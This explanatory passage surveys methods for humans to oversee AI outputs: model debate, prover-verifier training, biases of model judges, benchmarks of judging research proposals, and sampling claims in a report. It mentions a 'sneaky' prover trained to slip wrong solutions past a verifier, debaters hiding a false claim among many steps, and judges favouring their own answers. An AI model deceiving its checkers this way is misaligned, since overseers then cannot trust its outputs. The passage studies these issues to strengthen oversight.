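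Current models can do this with research mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mistranslation in one lemma of the Navier–Stokes paper. In under four minutes it found the missing derivative and gave page and line numbers for both versions, which a mathematician could look up. Because they had told it which lemma to check, the episode doesn't show how many mismatches it would find, or falsely report, across a whole paper.

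### Debate between models

A single persuasive model can convince people of a wrong answer roughly as easily as a right one. In a debate, a second model argues the other side, and the judge sees both cases. This should help the judge if lies are harder to defend than to expose.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about long stories. The two debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could see only their arguments and quotations. A tool marked the genuine quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one, made the judges more accurate, although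 you might fear the opposite effect if there were only one persuader.

Much of that gain may come from the quotations, which gave the judges facts they could not get otherwise. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had. When everyone had the same information, debate sometimes did better than letting the judge answer alone and sometimes did not.

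A dishonest debater can also win by breaking a false claim into so many steps that its opponent knows one of them must be wrong but can't find which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which this tactic fails, as long as the honest argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in probability. The result is a theorem, and no one has yet tested the method with human judges.

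### Explanations trained to be checkable

A developer can train the model to write answers that are easier to judge, instead of helping the judge. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with school-level maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, played one of two roles. It earned rewards in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. They then trained the verifier on solutions from both roles and repeated the cycle.

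People with little time judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on, even though the training involved no people. They judged the sneaky solutions less accurately, so the same process can also produce very effective deception. The model trained to be clear also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The method needs known answers to train on, so it may not carry over from school maths to tasks without an answer key, such as planning how to reduce risks from future AI systems.

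### Models as judges

Developers often have one model score another's outputs because it costs almost nothing. This assumes that better outputs get higher scores, but several biases distort the scores.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored their own summaries above those by other models and people, even when human raters saw no difference in quality. As the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, this preference grew. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested how models chose between products, scientific papers and films based on short descriptions. The models favoured items with AI-written descriptions more strongly than people did.

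A model's preference for its own answers is a bias only if those answers are no better than the alternatives. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used questions with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, mostly because those answers were right. But when a strong model was wrong, it was more likely than a weak one to prefer its own wrong answer. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this tendency. Models' preference for AI prose in general may also be less universal than it first seemed, since the models in Haverals and Martin's test of literary styles showed no such preference when the texts were unlabelled.

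Other biases persist in models from 2026. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two research proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. An overseer can reduce this order bias by asking once in each order and averaging the two probabilities.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* tests model judges on a task that has no quick check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so a general preference for AI writing can't affect the result. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% on a stricter measure that covers only 50 of the pairs.

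Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, agreed 60% of the time. The others scored within the range expected from guessing, with the lowest at about 41%. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models were guessing independently, the best would have roughly even odds of scoring that high. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 did have some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

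In the remaining 18 pairs, the proposals were written to answer the same question. Fable 5 must have done badly on these, since its overall score was only 60%. Baig and colleagues think that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, even though the instructions told them not to focus on that. Answering the question well seemed to drive 42% of the models' judgements on such pairs, compared with 5% on the others. Removing the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

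Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at this one. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here, though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation because its labels for 1,099 machine learning proposals come from conference reviewers' soundness scores.

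Polish is also a poor guide to the quality of research proposals. In a blind review for *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a human or model judge that rewards presentation will overrate them.

### One report with twenty claims

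Suppose a model has written a report containing 20 factual claims, two of which are false, and the overseer doesn't know how many or which. The overseer could read it through, trace five claims chosen at random, or trace all 20. The chance that a random five includes at least one false claim is

$$1 - \frac{15 \times 14}{20 \times 19} \approx 0.45$$

because 15 of the 20 claims go unchecked, and both false ones must be among them for the check to miss. The table assumes that tracing takes three minutes a claim and never misses an error. For reading, it assumes that the overseer notices one false claim in eleven, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did with confident text.

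| Check | Time | Chance of finding a false claim | False claims left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it through | 5 minutes | 17% | 1.8 |
| Trace a random five | 15 minutes | 45% | 1.5 |
| Trace all 20 | 60 minutes | 100% | 0 |

Finding no errors in five of the 20 claims is only weak evidence that the report is correct. If half of all such reports contained two false claims and the other half none, this result would raise the chance that the report is correct from 50% to only 64%. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two errors, the overseer would have to trace 14 claims, and it would then make sense to trace the remaining six as well.

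Sampling works much better for judging the system that writes the reports. If an overseer checks 500 claims, five from each of 100 reports, and a tenth are false, the overseer will find about 50 errors and know the error rate to within about three percentage points. That is enough to compare the system with another or decide whether to keep using it.

Which claims to check in a single report depends on how much harm a missed error would do. If the report is background reading for a meeting, 15 minutes is probably better spent on the claims its conclusion rests on than on five chosen at random. If it is a leaflet that lists 20 doses, someone should trace every dose to its source.
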